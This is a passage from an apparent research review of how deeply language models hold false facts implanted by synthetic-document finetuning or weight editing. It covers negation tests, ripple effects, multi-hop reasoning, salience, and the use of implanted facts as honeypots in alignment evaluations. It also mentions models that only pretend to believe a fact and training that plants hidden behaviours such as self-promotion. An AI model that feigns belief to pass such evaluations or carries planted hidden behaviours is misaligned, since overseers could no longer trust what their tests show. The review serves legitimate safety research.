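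Liu and colleagues tried nine editing methods on four datasets. All nine failed on all four, because the edited models gave much the same answers whether the prompt contained "is" or "is not".

The design of these methods makes the result less surprising. In ROME and its successors, the edited model looks up the new fact using a key taken from the last token of the subject's name. GPT-style models read from left to right, so the key at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The model therefore retrieves the same value, which was chosen to make "English" likely. Later layers would have to account for the "not", and the edit does nothing to make them do so.

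Negation alone may be a slightly unfair test, since an unedited model might also complete "is not" with whatever it associates with the subject. Two other results are harder to explain that way. When Liu and colleagues edited models with the negated sentence, that her mother language is *not* English, the models still answered "English" to the plain prompt. When the researchers asked whether it is true or false that her mother language is English, every method scored much lower than on the usual test. This question covers the same fact and is about as easy, but its right answer is not the word that the edit made likely.

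### The same answers from different documents

This objection applies less to SDF models, because their answers aren't triggered by a particular string of English words. Slocum and colleagues translated their open-ended questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and the SDF models' answers matched the implanted fact as often as in English, although all their training documents were in English. The researchers also tested for what they call a "trigger reflex" by surrounding each question with up to ten unrelated, provocative clauses. This can undo shallow finetuning, but it didn't lower the SDF models' scores.

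The topic of a question could still trigger the changed answer. A model might have learned to recite a passage about 450°F whenever someone asks about baking cakes, without connecting the figure to anything else it knows. An experiment on the variety of training documents suggests that something like this can happen. Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed only the number of distinct prompts that another model used to write them. With the fewest prompts, the corpus consisted entirely of paraphrases of the universe context, while with the most it included many kinds of document that mentioned the fact in many different situations.

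Greater variety made little difference to direct answers, but it greatly improved results on tests where the fact matters to a task or an estimate and the question doesn't ask about it. Two models could therefore give the same answers about cakes but differ widely in whether the new temperature affects anything else they do. A researcher who asked only direct questions would have concluded that paraphrases work just as well.

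Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with its existing knowledge. But part of the improvement may come from practice on similar material, since a varied corpus is more likely to include documents that resemble the indirect tests, such as a recipe page or a guide to commercial ovens. Either way, there was a large difference between the models that the direct score did not show.

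### A model that is only pretending

If someone is good at pretending to believe a claim, they will give the same answers as someone who believes it, so more direct questions won't reveal the difference. Slocum and colleagues gave an unmodified model the false universe context and told it to pretend the context was true and "Answer all questions as if the fact is true". The model did well on both the open-ended and the multiple-choice questions, but its score dropped sharply when it was also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. SDF models mostly kept to the implanted fact under similar instructions, which the researchers take as evidence that these models are not simply pretending.

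The control has a weakness, because its prompt now contains two conflicting instructions, one to pretend and one to scrutinise. The drop may show only that the model gave priority to the second. An SDF model has no written instruction to pretend, so the instruction to scrutinise has nothing to override, and a pretence trained into the weights might survive it. The drop also depends on the set-up. In the LessWrong experiment, the pretending Llama model scored 100% on four basic tests, and its scores stayed at or near 100% when the experimenter added two system prompts designed as stress tests.

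In a second comparison, Slocum and colleagues gave the model a reason to stop pretending by writing scenarios in which acting on the false fact would cause real harm, which the model is trained to avoid. For subtle falsehoods and pre-cutoff events, the model told to pretend responded in line with the false fact much less often than the SDF model did. This is probably the better of the two tests because it doesn't ask the model to stop pretending, but it works only if the training to avoid harm affects the model's responses more than the instruction to pretend does.

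### One law for calculation, another for criticism

The gravity model fails in a different way. It solves physics problems with the inverse cube law but calls the law false when asked for a critique. A calculation shows which law the model used, because doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to an eighth under the inverse cube law and to a quarter under the real inverse square law.

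If the researchers had set only physics problems, they would have recorded a belief in the inverse cube law, whereas critiques alone would have led them to record disbelief. The critiques may not show what the model really thinks either, because the question was leading. The researchers told the model that the text came from another language model "with some false beliefs" and asked what was false. In a passage about gravity, the wrong exponent is an obvious candidate.

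The slant can't be the whole explanation, though. The SDF model with the Kansas story was also told to find an error, and it quibbled about the status of a six-week abortion ban but repeated the central claim that the amendment had passed. The gravity model probably differs because the inverse square law appears so widely in its pretraining text. Finetuning may have added a second law without removing the first, so that the form of the question determines which one the model uses.

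### What a direct answer does establish

If the original model answers 350°F to a question and the altered model answers 450°F, the intervention has had an effect, and the altered model can state the new claim when someone raises the subject. If it gives the same answer when the question is reworded or translated, the effect doesn't depend on one phrase. But the model may still be pretending, or may have learned only a response tied to the topic, and it may answer a different kind of question differently.

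Failing a direct question is more informative than passing one. A model that still answers 350°F when asked directly is unlikely to use the implanted 450°F in a harder task, so researchers can use direct questions to quickly discard edits that didn't work. These questions can mislead if the model declines to answer for some other reason, such as when the question is about events after its knowledge cutoff.

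A honeypot works only if the model acts on the false fact without being asked about it. Slocum and colleagues describe this in their summary as applying the fact in relevant contexts as well as repeating it. For some other purposes, a changed answer is enough. A company that updates a chatbot with its new opening hours needs the right reply to customers who ask about them, and may not care whether the model draws any conclusions from the change.

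## Do related beliefs change along with the implanted fact?

A person who comes to believe that cakes bake at 450°F should also expect bakery ovens to wear out sooner, but should not change their mind about how long to boil an egg. Researchers can test a model in the same way, by asking about claims that the implanted fact makes more or less likely and about claims it doesn't affect.

Probability theory says how far a related belief should move. Let A be the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, and B the claim that most bakeries replace their ovens within ten years. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.8 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false. Its overall probability for B should then be

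P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A) + P(B|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose P(B | A) = 0.8 and P(B | not A) = 0.1. If the model starts out with P(A) = 0.05, then P(B) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.135. If training raises P(A) to 0.95 and leaves the two conditional probabilities unchanged, P(B) should rise to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.765. If P(B) stays near 0.135 instead, the model has learned A as an isolated statement without updating its belief in B.

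The change in P(B) equals the change in P(A) multiplied by the difference between the two conditional probabilities, here 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That difference is zero for a model that treats baking temperature and wear as unrelated, so a tester also needs to know the conditional probabilities. Most studies of edited models test consequences that follow almost by definition, which avoids the need to measure these probabilities.

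*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) splits consistency into two requirements. A model is coherent if the statements it assigns high probability to are compatible with one another, and complete if it also assigns high probability to whatever those statements imply. Standard training doesn't directly reward completeness, since it raises the probability of the statements in the training text but not necessarily of their consequences.

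Hase and colleagues tested edits in a setting where the correct probabilities are known. They trained a language model from scratch on noisy sentences generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. The Bayesian model gave the exact probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to each related claim after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these. Both models had learned from the same data, so unusual background beliefs are unlikely to explain the gap.

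### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit's ripple effect as the further changes it implies. If an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi to a new team, for example, his league and country of residence may have to change too. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test question. The examples below use an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

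| What the question tests | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical implication | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes |
| A fact about the new object | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Yes |
| A route through another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Another name for the subject | Who are the siblings of Prince Rogers Nelson? | Yes |
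| Other correct answers | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | No |
| Other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had already worked on the direct question, and only test questions that depended on facts the unedited model knew. The three editing methods they tried, including ROME and MEMIT, still averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy across models and sets of facts. Accuracy varied widely between tests. It was at least 86.8% in every setting on questions that used another name for the subject. But when ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the model answered only 26.5% of the questions about logical implications correctly, and about 38% of each kind that required combining facts. It also got just 37.6% right on other facts about the subject, which should have stayed the same, so an edit that gave Prince a new brother could make the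 model wrong about his mother.

Edits to facts about popular subjects are especially unlikely to carry over to related facts. When GPT-J was edited with ROME, its accuracy on the logical implications of the edits was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this happens because popular subjects have more related facts to update.

An edit can leave related knowledge unchanged, but it can also disturb that knowledge without correcting it. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of the editing method ROME on a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and found the second problem was more common. The model still gave the old answer in only about a fifth of the failures. In 45% it declined to answer, with text such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong or unrelated answer.

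The same LLaMA model scored 29 points higher on average when the researchers left its weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". The model could evidently work out many of the fact's consequences from the prompt. This doesn't show what the model believes, since it was told to imagine the fact, but it suggests that the lower scores after editing come more from how the edited weights supply the fact than from the model's ability to reason from it.

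### Questions with several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on questions that join two to four facts in a chain. For example, in which city is the employer of WALL-E's creator headquartered? The real answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and his employer, Pixar, is headquartered there. Two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the answer should change to Beijing.

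The researchers used only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact before editing. They asked each question in three wordings and counted it as a success if the model got any of them right.

| GPT-J | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the question directly | Answers after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Edited with ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
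| Edited with MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The edited models knew nearly all the separate facts but could seldom combine them. Writing out the steps helped, but the ROME model still did only half as well as the unedited one. Before any edit (top row), GPT-J failed most of these questions despite knowing every fact in them, so part of the weakness was there before editing. The same gap appears in ordinary knowledge. In *Omanic*, a benchmark from 2026, models that got every step right still answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly when they had to reply directly.

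### The reversal curse

Finetuning a model on a fact sometimes fails to teach it the same fact in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the description before the name. The largest model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. Models trained with the name first also failed when asked for the name, giving the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

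As with ripple effects, the failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. It also occurs without finetuning on invented facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat the GPT-4 result as tentative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the model's training text.

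Later work traced much of the problem to the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy on reversed questions, compared with 0% for Llama. A modified form of finetuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which also greatly improved performance on reversals. They note that more data alone doesn't solve the problem, because many facts are rare even in trillions of tokens.

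The reversal test is of limited use for measuring belief depth. If a model can often recall ordinary facts in only one direction, an implanted fact with the same limitation is no shallower. Passing the test may also be weak evidence of depth, since 40,000 varied documents are likely to state a fact in both directions.

### Combining two facts learned separately

A model that answers a two-step question about the real world may have read the answer somewhere. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by inventing both facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such trios of two people and a city, with each fact in its own document and in 30 wordings. For 450 trios, the training data also included a question that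 combined the two facts, asking in which city the first person's spouse was born, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers then asked the models the same question about the other 243 trios.

The models recalled the separate facts perfectly. They did well on the combined questions when they could reason in writing first, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

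Direct answers became possible when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when only the first fact was invented. In the second case, Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to say who created that language, which it could know from pretraining. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. The model knew the second fact only about 65% of the time, so this figure understates how well it combined the two facts.

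SDF resembles these successful cases more than the failed one. Claims from one universe context appear together in the same documents, and most of their consequences involve something the model had already learned, such as what heat does to metal. Mechanistic editing inserts each claim separately, which is closer to the conditions under which Balesni and colleagues found that models did not combine facts at all. Slocum and colleagues found that their mechanistic edits often implanted one aspect or consequence of a story but not a coherent whole.

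In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled which invented people appeared in training text that combined facts about them. Even with 97% accuracy on single facts, models failed to combine them without written reasoning. The researchers tried nine ways of adding combined facts to the training text, which helped models answer new questions about the people in the added text but never about anyone else. If SDF works similarly, a model will combine a new fact with other knowledge only if some of the documents already do so. This may be one reason that varied documents work better than paraphrases.

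*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the order of the steps matters. Models that knew both facts generalised reliably when the second step followed patterns from training, but failed when it didn't. An implanted fact should therefore be easier to use as the first step than as the second. A model asked only how hot the oven should be for a Victoria sponge faces the harder order, because it has to recognise the sponge as a cake before it can apply the new temperature. According to *DiscoLoop* (2026), much longer training can teach a network to combine two facts, but the skill fails completely on questions outside the training distribution.

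### Where a model retrieves a finetuned fact

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason why combining facts is so hard. They took a model and a version of it finetuned on new facts about films, such as which actors starred together. As the model read a prompt, they used the finetuned weights for some tokens and the original weights for the rest. If the model still gave the new fact, using the finetuned weights on those tokens was enough to retrieve it.

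With finetuned weights at only the first actor's name and the last token before the answer, the four models performed nearly as well as with finetuned weights throughout. With finetuned weights everywhere except these positions, accuracy was close to zero. Nief and colleagues infer that the models use the new information through two routes, though one was sometimes enough. In enrichment, the model attaches the information to a name as it processes the name. In recall, it retrieves the information just before it answers, mainly in the feed-forward blocks of the final layers.

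Nief and colleagues tested only single-step questions, but both routes seem poorly suited to questions with more steps. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" doesn't mention Hay, so the model has no token at which to attach Hay's birthplace to Hay's name. And if the model identifies Hay only in its final layers, it has few layers left to look up anything else. Written reasoning avoids both problems because once the model has written "Hay", the name passes through every layer.

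The same reasoning helps explain the MQuAKE scores. ROME ties an edit to the last token of its subject's name, and the University of Glasgow's name does not appear in the question about WALL-E. The edit that moves the university to Beijing may therefore have no effect unless the model writes the name.

But a shortage of layers can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues trained the first fact of each pair into the early layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into later ones, so that the model could look them up in the right order. Direct answers stayed near chance. If order were the only obstacle, about half of the pairs should have worked even without this intervention, since randomly placed facts would be in the right order half the time. The researchers suspect instead that the result of the first lookup is in the wrong form for the second. Training on "Russ is married to Hay"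 teaches the model to produce an internal state that leads it to output the word "Hay", and that state may not work for looking up facts about Hay.

### Neighbouring beliefs after SDF

All of this concerns short facts with definite answers, but most consequences of an SDF story are only probable. An experiment on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights measured such consequences. The experimenter used SDF to implant three egregious falsehoods, one per model: the cake story, a dwarf planet discovered in 2024, and arithmetic whose results depend on location. The experimenter paired each falsehood with 20 statements it would make more likely, their negations, and 20 unrelated statements. Before and after training, a truth probe assigned each statement a probability of being true.

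In the smaller model, the probability of the cake claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and the average for its consequences rose from 0.48 to 0.75. In the larger model, the claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the average for its consequences fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.45. By the formula above, the claim's rise of 0.38 should have raised that average by about 0.27 if the conditional probabilities differed by 0.7, but nobody measured that difference. The arithmetic story affected its consequences more than the cake claim did in the larger model. The claim rose from 0.40 to 0.94, its consequences rose from 0.44 to 0.60, and their negations fell from 0.54 to 0.28.

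The new beliefs spread more widely in the smaller model, but its verdicts on unrelated statements also changed, so some of that spread was probably indiscriminate. The probe also became less reliable. In the larger model, the average gap between the probe's scores for plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the story. Part of any shift could therefore come from the model representing truth less clearly in general. The results show that implanting a fact with SDF can also change a model's beliefs about the fact's consequences, but three stories and two small models are too few to show how often this happens.

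*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) measured how far the effects of training spread beyond the training topics. Models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted their sentiment on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour on other tasks didn't change. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views also produced shifts that faded with distance from the original topics, but those shifts did affect a later task that tested for gender bias.

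This result is less favourable to SDF than those of Slocum and colleagues, who found that implanted facts often affected answers to indirectly related questions. But the two studies tested different things. A lower bakery budget can contradict the claim that ovens run at 450°F, whereas someone can accept a set of facts about factory farming without changing their attitude to anything else. If a distant attitude doesn't change, the model may have failed to generalise or may have responded reasonably to the documents, and it is hard to tell which without knowing the model's conditional probabilities.

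### Neighbourhood consistency

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, turned the idea of checking neighbouring facts into a score, which they call Neighbor-Consistency Belief. They ask a model the target question many times, along with about eight questions on related facts, such as prerequisites and implications. If p* is the share of correct answers to the target question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours, the score is

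S = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

The second factor is a geometric mean, which low values pull down more than they would an ordinary average. Suppose a model always gets the target right, and its shares of correct answers on four neighbours are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The ordinary average of those four shares is 0.69, but the score is 0.59. If the model always got one of the neighbours wrong, the score would be zero.

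Xu and colleagues tested true facts that the models already knew, not implanted ones. On 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, accuracy fell to 33.8% when they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer. The model's performance on related questions helped to predict which answers would withstand misleading context. In a milder version of the peer-pressure test, accuracy fell by 17.6 points for the 35% of facts with the highest scores on related questions and by 28.8 points for the 35% with the lowest. Training designed to keep answers stable across contexts made newly learned facts about 30% less brittle.

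The score could serve as a standard for implanted facts, since it shows how unstable ordinary knowledge can be. But in its current form it doesn't measure ripple effects. The neighbours of a fact about a mathematician are mostly other facts about the same person, and a model could know them all without inferring any of them from the target fact. To test an implanted fact, researchers would have to choose neighbours whose answers should change and work out the new answers.

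### When the right consequences are undetermined

Working out the new answers is sometimes impossible, as when an edit makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots without specifying their country. It can also be hard to tell how much a belief should change. Hase and colleagues give the example that learning an animal is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous.

The inverse cube law of gravity determines some consequences but leaves others open. The length of the Earth's year also depends on the constant that sets the overall strength of gravity, which the implanted fact doesn't mention. Some value of that constant would keep the year at 365 days on a circular orbit. The law does determine the ratio between two planets' years. On circular orbits, the length of a year would grow with the square of the distance from the Sun, instead of with its 1.5th power. Jupiter is about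 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last 27 Earth years rather than 12. The orbits would also be unstable, and a slight disturbance could send a planet spiralling inwards or away, so a model that applied the law rigorously might conclude that the solar system shouldn't exist.

A universe context can settle such questions by stating some of the fact's likely implications, such as whether the year changes. But the documents then repeat those implications, so the model learns some of them directly. If the documents say that bakeries replace their ovens often, a model that later says so may be remembering the claim rather than inferring it from the temperature.

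Akyürek and colleagues train a model to change related beliefs along with a new fact. Their method has the model write out what the fact implies or contradicts, discards whatever is inconsistent with it, and finetunes the model on the rest. Accuracy improved by 3% to 26% across three datasets, including MQuAKE and a reversal test. The model still works out the consequences, but before finetuning rather than when someone asks a question.

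A model can count as deeply believing an implanted fact even if it was taught the consequences directly, because pretraining teaches many consequences of ordinary facts directly too. Pretraining text about cakes includes recipes, oven manuals and complaints about burnt sponges, so a model doesn't have to derive all of that from the baking temperature. But whether a model was taught the consequences or inferred them matters for predicting what it will do in a situation that none of the documents covered. To test whether it can infer them, researchers could search the training documents for each consequence they plan to test and report separately on those that never appear. The two-hop experiments suggest that models would do much better on these questions if they could reason in writing before answering.

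## Does the model use the fact in tasks that never mention it?

Studies of related beliefs mostly ask short questions with one right answer. But people often ask language models for something longer, such as a program, a plan or advice, and any relevant fact the model believes should shape what it writes. Slocum and colleagues test this in three ways, using questions that neither state the implanted fact nor ask about it. Sutradhar and Roger later reused all three tests on other models.

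In the downstream tasks, the model has to produce something that depends on the fact. For the cake story, it writes code for a smart oven or builds a web page with a sample recipe. If the code needs a preset for cakes, the model has to choose a temperature because the prompt doesn't supply one.

Each causal question is about a consequence of the fact. For example, one is about heat-related safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens, which should be stricter if the ovens run hotter.

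The third test uses Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built on a chain of guesses. For example, the model might estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The answer depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

### How much should an estimate change?

A calculation that isn't one of the study's items illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the heat an oven loses each hour is proportional to the difference between its temperature and that of a 70°F kitchen. The difference is 280 degrees at 350°F and 380 degrees at 450°F, so the hotter oven loses about 36% more heat (380/280 ≈ 1.36). A bakery that spends $5,000 a year replacing lost heat at 350°F would spend about $6,800 at 450°F.

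The difference could disappear if the model also assumes that cakes bake faster in a hotter oven, since a 26% shorter baking time would keep the heat lost per cake the same. Even a 36% difference is small for a Fermi estimate, which can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The final figure is therefore weak evidence of which temperature the model assumed.

The judge looks at the assumptions in the answer. It classifies the answer as consistent with the implanted fact only if the model treats specific details of the false story as normal practice, such as baking at 450°F or using a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

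A model can therefore pass the test even if the fact has no effect on its calculation. Slocum and colleagues show three answers to a question related to the Fibonacci story, in which traders are unconsciously drawn to prices in Fibonacci ratios. The question asks how much tuition revenue universities in the northeastern United States earn from graduate programmes that combine behavioural psychology with quantitative finance. If the story were true, we would expect more demand for these programmes.

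| Model | Mentions the implanted effect | Programmes | Students per programme | Annual tuition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDF | Yes | 14 | 68 | $64,350 | $66.0 million |
| System prompt | Yes | 23 | 20 | $50,000 | $23.0 million |
| Mechanistically edited | No | 17 | 25 | $55,000 | $23.4 million |

The SDF model gives the Fibonacci effect as a reason universities created these programmes, but it assumes fewer programmes than either of the other models. Its total is higher because it assumes larger classes and higher fees and adds $12.7 million in research partnerships. It doesn't connect any of these numbers to the effect. The prompted model also mentions the effect, but its estimate is almost the same as the one from the edited model, which doesn't mention it. Three answers can't show how often this happens, but they show that a model can mention a fact in an estimate without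 using it to reach the number.

### How the judge treats silence

The judge follows different instructions in each of the three tests. In the downstream tasks, it counts an answer only if the answer contains specific knowledge that the model couldn't have picked up from the wording of the task.

This precaution is necessary because the prompts can contain hints. In one task, the model has to repair a trading algorithm, and the prompt mentions that retail traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. Real traders use Fibonacci levels as a charting tool. The mechanistically edited model's answer included these levels but none of the false research, and Slocum and colleagues describe that answer as not using the implanted fact.

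The instructions also differ on answers that mention neither version of the fact. For causal questions, the judge usually counts such an answer towards the reference fact, on the grounds that a model that hadn't learned the false story wouldn't mention it. For Fermi estimates, the judge marks the answer as ambiguous and drops it, and it does the same with generic answers in downstream tasks.

Suppose a model gives 20 answers, of which six use details of the false story, two use details of the true one and twelve use neither. The Fermi rule leaves out the last twelve, so the implanted belief rate is 6 out of 8, or 75%. The causal rule includes them, so the rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%. Rates from tests that use different rules therefore aren't directly comparable.

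A high rate on the downstream or Fermi test means that when the model took a side, it usually chose the implanted fact. The model may still have used the fact in fewer than half of the tasks, so someone setting a honeypot would also need to know the share of all answers in which the model used it.

### Which methods pass

The persuasive system prompt and SDF led the model to use implanted facts in all three tests, while mechanistic editing did not. In the downstream tasks, the prompted and SDF models had high implanted belief rates in every plausibility category except egregious falsehoods.

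Some of the effects were on questions only distantly related to the implanted fact. For example, implanting a false inverse cube law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The connection is reasonable, since planetary orbits would be unstable under such a law.

The result is more impressive for SDF than for prompting. A prompted model has the false fact in its context while it works, but the SDF model learned it from documents that look very different from a request to write software with a set of tools. The variety of those documents matters a great deal for these tasks, although it makes little difference to direct answers. But both methods pass the generality tests, so these tests can't distinguish a model that has adopted a fact from one that is following its prompt.

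Models probably use egregious falsehoods less often in these tasks because so much pretraining text contradicts them. A model asked for a recipe page can draw on thousands of real recipes as well as the synthetic documents.

The unedited model already scores high on post-cutoff events, because the implanted versions are often less surprising than what actually happened. For example, a model whose training text ends before December 2024 will probably name Assad's government if asked which authorities an aid agency in Damascus should negotiate with in 2025. It would give the same answer if it believed the implanted story that the regime crushed the uprising. For these events, the increase over the unedited model's score is therefore more informative than the score itself.

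Like the SDF models, the prompted model answered direct questions in Korean and three other languages as it did in English. This shows that the fact is available to the models in those languages, but not that they would use it in tasks that don't mention it. A harder test would be to ask in Korean for the smart oven code.

### Recall without use

A model can state an implanted fact correctly when asked and still not use it. Researchers who build alignment evaluations with SDF have run into this problem when the fact affected neither their models' reasoning nor their actions in the evaluation.

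A model may fail to use the fact because nothing in the task prompts the model to recall it. Someone repairing a program has little reason to think about what regulators prefer, even if they read about it last week. Another possible cause is the tag at the start of every synthetic training document, which teaches the model to bring up the fact mainly after the tag, while evaluations don't include the tag.

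Some researchers therefore train without a tag. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes doing this with documents intended to make a model write a particular marker in its outputs. Researchers have also omitted the ordinary web text for the same reason, or made the documents more similar to the evaluation tasks. The most direct approach is to put the evaluation's own prompts at the start of the training documents. This can make a model use the fact much more, but can also make it write like a web page and do badly as an assistant.

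Training on documents that resemble the test makes it easier to pass, so passing is weaker evidence of belief depth. Such training is still fine for a team that only needs the behaviour in one evaluation.

To judge fairly whether a model uses an implanted fact unusually rarely, researchers could measure how often it uses true facts that it recalls equally well in similar tasks. The implanted belief rate doesn't reliably show when a model fails to use the implanted fact, because two of the three tests exclude answers that use neither version of the fact.

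### Raising the fact where it doesn't belong

The opposite failure is excessive salience, where the model brings up the implanted fact when it is irrelevant. *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025), by Alex Cloud and Stewart Slocum, explains why training on a single topic might cause this. Finetuning changes a model's representations to better predict the training text, so if all of that text is about one topic, the model may overrepresent that topic everywhere. Cloud and Slocum also suspect that knowledge learned this way generalises less well to related tasks, so a model that mentions a fact too often could still fail to apply it where it is relevant.

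To measure salience, Slocum and colleagues asked questions at three distances from each implanted fact. One fact was that an advisory committee of the FDA, the US drug regulator, had unanimously backed the drug Relyvrio for ALS, a neurological disease. The closest questions were on the same topic, such as how the FDA evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases. More distant questions included what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. The third kind was unrelated to the fact but contained words that might trigger it. In one, a user writing a novel about a drug salesperson asked how to make committee votes emotionally moving. One model wrote a scene about a doctor whose sister had died of ALS, and gave the false trial results for Relyvrio.

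The researchers counted any mention of the drug or the vote, whether or not the model got the facts right. This separates salience from belief. For example, a model that kept bringing up Relyvrio to say that the committee was divided would have high salience without believing the implanted version.

The researchers also told models that their recent finetuning had included false information and asked what it might be. Models trained on synthetic documents alone sometimes identified the topic, but they did so about as often when the researchers described the information as true. The models were apparently naming whatever was easiest to recall, so their answers were not evidence that they had recognised the fact as false.

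Asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs was especially effective at exposing the implanted fact. This was partly because the documents contained words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. Slocum and colleagues recommend checking that the model writing the documents doesn't present the fact as unexpected.

The fact's salience is also visible in the model's activations. The researchers ran a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on 2,000 samples of unrelated web text, before and after implanting the fact, and averaged the difference in activations. When they converted this average into the words it most strongly suggested, many were about the fact. When they pushed the model's activations further in the same direction, it wrote text resembling the training documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025)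 examines such traces in more detail and questions whether narrowly finetuned models are realistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

### Reducing salience

Mixing the synthetic documents with an equal number of web pages made models bring up the implanted fact less often. Adding the tag made them bring it up even less, and left them almost completely unable to name the fact when told about their finetuning. The final models still mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model did.

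Salience rose again when the researchers left out the web text. When they trained the model to produce the tag as well as read it, the model adopted the implanted fact less strongly, especially on the causal questions and when it compared the true and false universe contexts.

They also tried several alternatives. Cutting the corpus from 40,000 documents to 8,000 greatly reduced salience but weakened belief. Penalising the model for changing its predictions on web text helped only when the penalty was very large, and worked less well than the tag. Training on synthetic conversations mixed with ordinary ones was also workable.

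These experiments help answer the important objection that salience could inflate the generality scores. A model that brings up Relyvrio in every conversation about medicine will also bring it up when it is relevant, and the judge may take this as evidence that the model has integrated the fact with its other knowledge.

An answer from the Fibonacci SDF model illustrates the concern. A university committee asks whether finance students should take courses in psychology and neuroscience. The model recommends the courses, which would make sense if it believed the story. But it also repeats Dr. Marconi's discovery, the brain scans, the 14 million trades and the hedge fund's improved predictions. Someone who knew the fact as ordinary knowledge might have mentioned one of these.

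Slocum and colleagues found that web text and the tag reduced salience but had little effect on the depth of belief. This is good evidence that the generality scores of their final models don't come mainly from salience, because if they did, the implanted belief rate should have fallen by a similar amount. Researchers could check further by giving each model relevant and irrelevant tasks of the same kind and comparing how often it brings up the fact in each. For example, using 450°F in a cake recipe but not in instructions for boiling eggs would show that a model has learned where the fact applies.

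The tag seems to have a bigger drawback when the aim is to change behaviour. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on documents describing hidden behaviours, such as self-promotion, start to treat unrelated fictional things as real. They call this side effect reality drift, and measured it by having a model complete sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". The original Qwen model with 14 billion weights gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real. After training on the documents, the average was 55%.

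Adding the tag reduced the average probability that these models gave to made-up things being real from 58.8% to 27.7%. But it also lowered their average score for the intended behaviour by 12.8 points out of 100. Nutter and colleagues propose instead training the adapter on the pretrained model, before assistant training, and then adding it to the finished assistant. With this method, the tag still lowered the behaviour score by 9.6 points.

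Researchers therefore have to choose a recipe for implanting the fact that suits their purpose. They need low salience if they want to study what a model does with a fact it has no special reason to mention. They may accept higher salience if they want the model to act on the fact in a particular evaluation, but then they can't treat its frequent use of the fact as a sign that it holds the fact like any other.

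### When the documents describe the model itself

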